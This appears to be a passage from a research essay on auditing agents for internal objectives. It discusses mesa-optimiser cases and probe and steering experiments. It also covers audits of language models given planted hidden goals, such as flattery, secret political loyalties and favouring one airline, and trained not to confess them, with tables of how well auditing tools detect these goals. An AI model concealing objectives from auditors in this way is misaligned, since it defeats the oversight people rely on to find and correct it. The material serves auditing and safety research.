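Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, an observer can describe any object as maximising some objective, even if that objective is only to behave as it does. Skilful behaviour therefore can't prove that an agent is a mesa-optimiser.

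*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a post from the research organisation FAR AI, presented the Sokoban agent as the first clear-cut example. Part of the evidence came from levels that the agent solved only when it had six extra steps to think. With those steps, it took much longer to place the first three boxes, but about the same time to place the fourth. It seems to have stopped taking quick points that made the level unsolvable. One reader asked whether the extra time might only let the network extract more complex features of the board, as a deeper network would.

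The path channels, which hold competing routes until one suppresses the other, largely answer that objection. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares the network with a conventional search program and finds counterparts to the components such a program needs: a representation of situations, a model of which situations can follow from them, a way to select which possibilities to explore, and a way to choose among the resulting plans. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

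The case against calling the agent a mesa-optimiser concerns its objective. The strength of each route shows how the agent ranks it but doesn't include the penalty for each step, and no one has found a separate representation of the objective that could be replaced with another. The researchers' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call the agent a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but describe what the team found inside it as "sort of a value function".

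Whether a simpler network counts as an optimizer depends on the definition. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a network trained on pictures of solved mazes. The network appears to mark dead ends and spread the marks back to each junction until only the path between two points remains unmarked. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow for studying more capable systems. The network has no apparent need to score whole paths, since each maze has only one solution.

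The Sokoban agent does more than this because it chooses between workable routes. It clearly searches, but it counts as a mesa-optimiser only if a ranking rule built into the weights counts as an explicitly represented objective. A value loss also trained all its recurrent layers, so its search is not evidence that a policy-only network would develop the same search.

### Success, objectives and plans

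An auditor may want to find an agent's forecast of success at its assigned task, the objective by which it judges outcomes, or its plan. Finding one may not reveal the others. A plan describes what the agent may do but not its purpose, and the agent may not follow it. Leela, for example, sometimes represents a winning continuation without playing its first move. A forecast of success is informative only if the auditor knows what the agent treats as success.

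Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or red things. Suppose it seeks red things and internally estimates its chance of reaching one. An auditor trains a probe on the same mazes, labelling each attempt by whether the agent reached the door. The labels would be the same if they recorded whether it reached something red, so the probe can fit the agent's estimate perfectly.

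The auditor then tests the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red crate. The agent heads for the crate, and its estimate rises to 0.9. The probe outputs a 90 per cent chance of reaching the door.

New labels from mazes with blue doors would not solve the problem. When a red crate is nearby, the probe might correctly give the agent a 10 per cent chance of reaching the door. The auditor could then conclude that the agent expects to fail, when it is about to reach its actual goal, the crate. The labels define success as reaching the door, so a probe trained on them can't reveal that the agent has a different goal. An auditor could compare labels for doors with labels for red objects, but only after thinking of red objects as a possible goal.

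Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there are always more such alternatives. If a mouse runs towards cheese, it might want that particular piece, any cheese, or only part of what cheese contains. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be fully objective. But an auditor may not need a complete description of the goal. Showing that an agent will abandon its task for a red crate is useful even if nobody knows exactly which shades of red attract it.

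### Moving the goal inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a trained agent with a similar ambiguity, a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When they placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network was trained with PPO and had a value head, so it was not policy-only.

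The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two destinations, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the walking distance. Because the mazes have walls, the straight-line distance doesn't determine how soon the agent can collect its reward, so this looks more like a reaction to nearby cheese than a careful estimate of return.

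About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. This changed the agent's most probable action in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

They could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to the chosen square. In small mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the agent's usual route to the corner were harder to target.

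Retargeting needs no labels for success, although the researchers still had to guess that cheese was a possible goal. The edits also seem to change where the network registers the cheese rather than how much the agent values it. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers calculated the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, often as if the agent could not see the cheese. Adding it had no effect, whereas adding a signal for the cheese's value should have made the cheese more attractive. The researchers found a representation of one goal, but no score comparing the cheese with the corner.

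Behaviour can suggest other goals to test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. Labels for reaching the goal would not reveal this attraction. However, the attraction might be a habit learned from text about games, without any internal estimate of the key's value. OpenAI has also not described the model's training in enough detail to rule out a value loss.

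### Searching without naming the objective

The unsupervised probe used on Pong needed no reward labels, but in the policy network it tracked the ball's position instead of value. The method is also only suited to games with two opposing players.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) instead looks for whatever is unusual about a model. The researchers gave language models from the Mistral and Qwen families three hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and inserting support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then used features from a set of reference models to reconstruct each model's activations, subtracted the reconstruction, and searched the remainder for new features.

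Some of the features the researchers found were 5 to 22 times as active, on average, when a model was expressing its planted objective as in ordinary answers. Suppressing these features eliminated the planted behaviour, but only if the researchers kept suppressing them while the model wrote its answer. Suppressing them for the prompt alone had no effect.

The method doesn't require a label describing the objective, but the researchers used prompts they knew would bring out the behaviour. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to find such prompts first. The features might represent the dessert brand only as a topic, and not a preference for outcomes in which people buy it.

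### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators look for a planted objective without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, and later researchers have reused several of their techniques. One is to have the model write the user's next message, which may reveal information it has learned to withhold when it answers as the assistant.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests larger and easier to repeat. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models, and none of the added training used a value loss.

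Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
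| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

The best tools did not examine activations. Tools that did were most useful on models trained on documents and less strongly trained against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, and tools that helped with easy models often made the investigator do worse on harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator may neglect a useful tool, fail to distinguish its signal from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

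These results reflect how one investigator used the tools, so they don't rule out useful evidence in the activations. A correct guess also doesn't show that a model evaluates outcomes. A model can flatter users because it has learned to write flattering sentences, without predicting how users will react.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests whether training can make models report a hidden objective when questioned. One objective is to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. To make the test harder, the researchers also supply a decoy objective that would explain the suspicious actions without revealing the true one. The hidden objective is in the model's prompt, and reporting an instruction it has just read may be much easier than reporting an objective trained into its weights.

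### A test sequence for a policy-only agent

A more direct search for evaluation would proceed in stages. The table shows what an auditor could conclude from each test of a hypothetical agent trained only by imitation to walk through a building and fetch the object named in its instruction.

| Test | Positive result | Null result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on some tasks and predict success on others | The activations contain information about success that carries over to new tasks | The probe may have learned separate cues for each task, or needed more data |
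| Fit the same probe to image encoders that never learned to act | If the policy's activations predict better, they add something to the visible scene | If the encoders do as well, the signal probably consists of visible facts |
| Change the instruction but keep the scene the same | The signal depends on the goal as well as the scene | The signal describes the scene, or the agent ignores the instruction |
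| Edit the signal | The agent's behaviour depends on the edited activations | The agent may not use the signal, or may have another copy |
| Compare the new choices with those an evaluation predicts | The agent probably uses the signal to evaluate outcomes | The signal affects behaviour in some other way |

Zhang and colleagues also tested their robot policies in stages and point out that the stage at which a signal stops being useful is a finding. Robot policies have passed the first test on some benchmarks but barely pass the second.

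For the third test, the auditor could place a key in an open room and a coin behind a difficult obstacle. With the same image, the signal should be higher when the instruction names the key than when it names the coin. Swapping the two objects should reverse the result, which would rule out a preference for the word "key".

The auditor must also check that the instruction affects what the agent does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested robot policies with empty instructions. On one set of tasks, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, fell only from 99.2 to 96.0 per cent, apparently because the scene made the task obvious. On another set, where the policy needed the instruction to choose between goals, the rate fell from 98.8 to 12.0 per cent. Only the second set would be suitable for this test.

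A null result is most interesting if the agent fetches the coin no matter which object the instruction names, because the signal might then be an evaluation of a different objective. The auditor could test this by moving the coin or making it harder to reach, and checking whether the signal follows the agent's chance of getting it.

The fourth test can produce large effects unrelated to evaluation. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of Pi0.5, a policy-only robot network, during one task and inserted them while it attempted another. The robot followed the first task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 attempts. In a similar test on a physical arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm reached for the old position and closed on empty air or whatever block was there. The activations evidently encoded movement to a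 particular location, so changing them was not equivalent to changing a preference.

The final test therefore needs a specific prediction. Suppose the agent can take route A, worth 0.60, take route B, worth 0.55, or leave through an exit for a guaranteed reward of 0.65. If the agent is soft-optimal with a temperature of 0.05, its choices should change as follows.

| Edit to the estimated values | Route A | Route B | Exit |
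|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Raise both routes by 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Raise only route B by 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Raising both estimates should make the agent leave less often, without changing how strongly it prefers A to B. A signal that encoded only "walk forward" or "turn left" would probably not produce this pattern across many different layouts. Real agents won't match the predicted numbers exactly, but each change should have the predicted sign, and edits of the same size in random directions should not have the same effects.

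Even this result would not reveal the agent's whole objective. It would show that the signal ranks these outcomes, but the auditor would have to vary the outcomes to find out what raises the signal. For example, if the signal rises for any shiny object, the agent may have learned to seek shiny things during training on coins.

### When the tests find nothing

A network without a value head may still estimate value internally. If an engineer removed AlphaZero's value head after training, the trunk would compute the same activations and the policy head would choose the same moves. Training without a value loss removes one reason for a network to represent value, but choosing good actions may still provide another.

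A probe can also fail for many reasons. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent encoded a rough map of its surroundings nonlinearly, so a linear probe could miss it. Timing also mattered, because the model's activations held more information about the layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and shifted toward the next action afterwards. An auditor who examined only the activations just before an action might miss a plan that the model had already used.

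The labels may also describe the wrong quantity. Probes for the value head's output in the Sokoban agent did not reveal the route strengths that determined its choices. Likewise, an agent whose objective differs from its assigned task might have a precise evaluation that poorly predicts success at that task. Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", because the model behind the measurement may be inadequate.

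A null result is stronger evidence if the auditor has shown that the method can detect value in a similar agent. The auditor could train a second agent with the same architecture and data but add a value loss, then apply the same probe to both. If the probe found value in the second agent but did no better on the policy-only agent than on an untrained network, the policy-only agent would probably lack a signal of that form in the layers tested. It could still evaluate outcomes in a different form.
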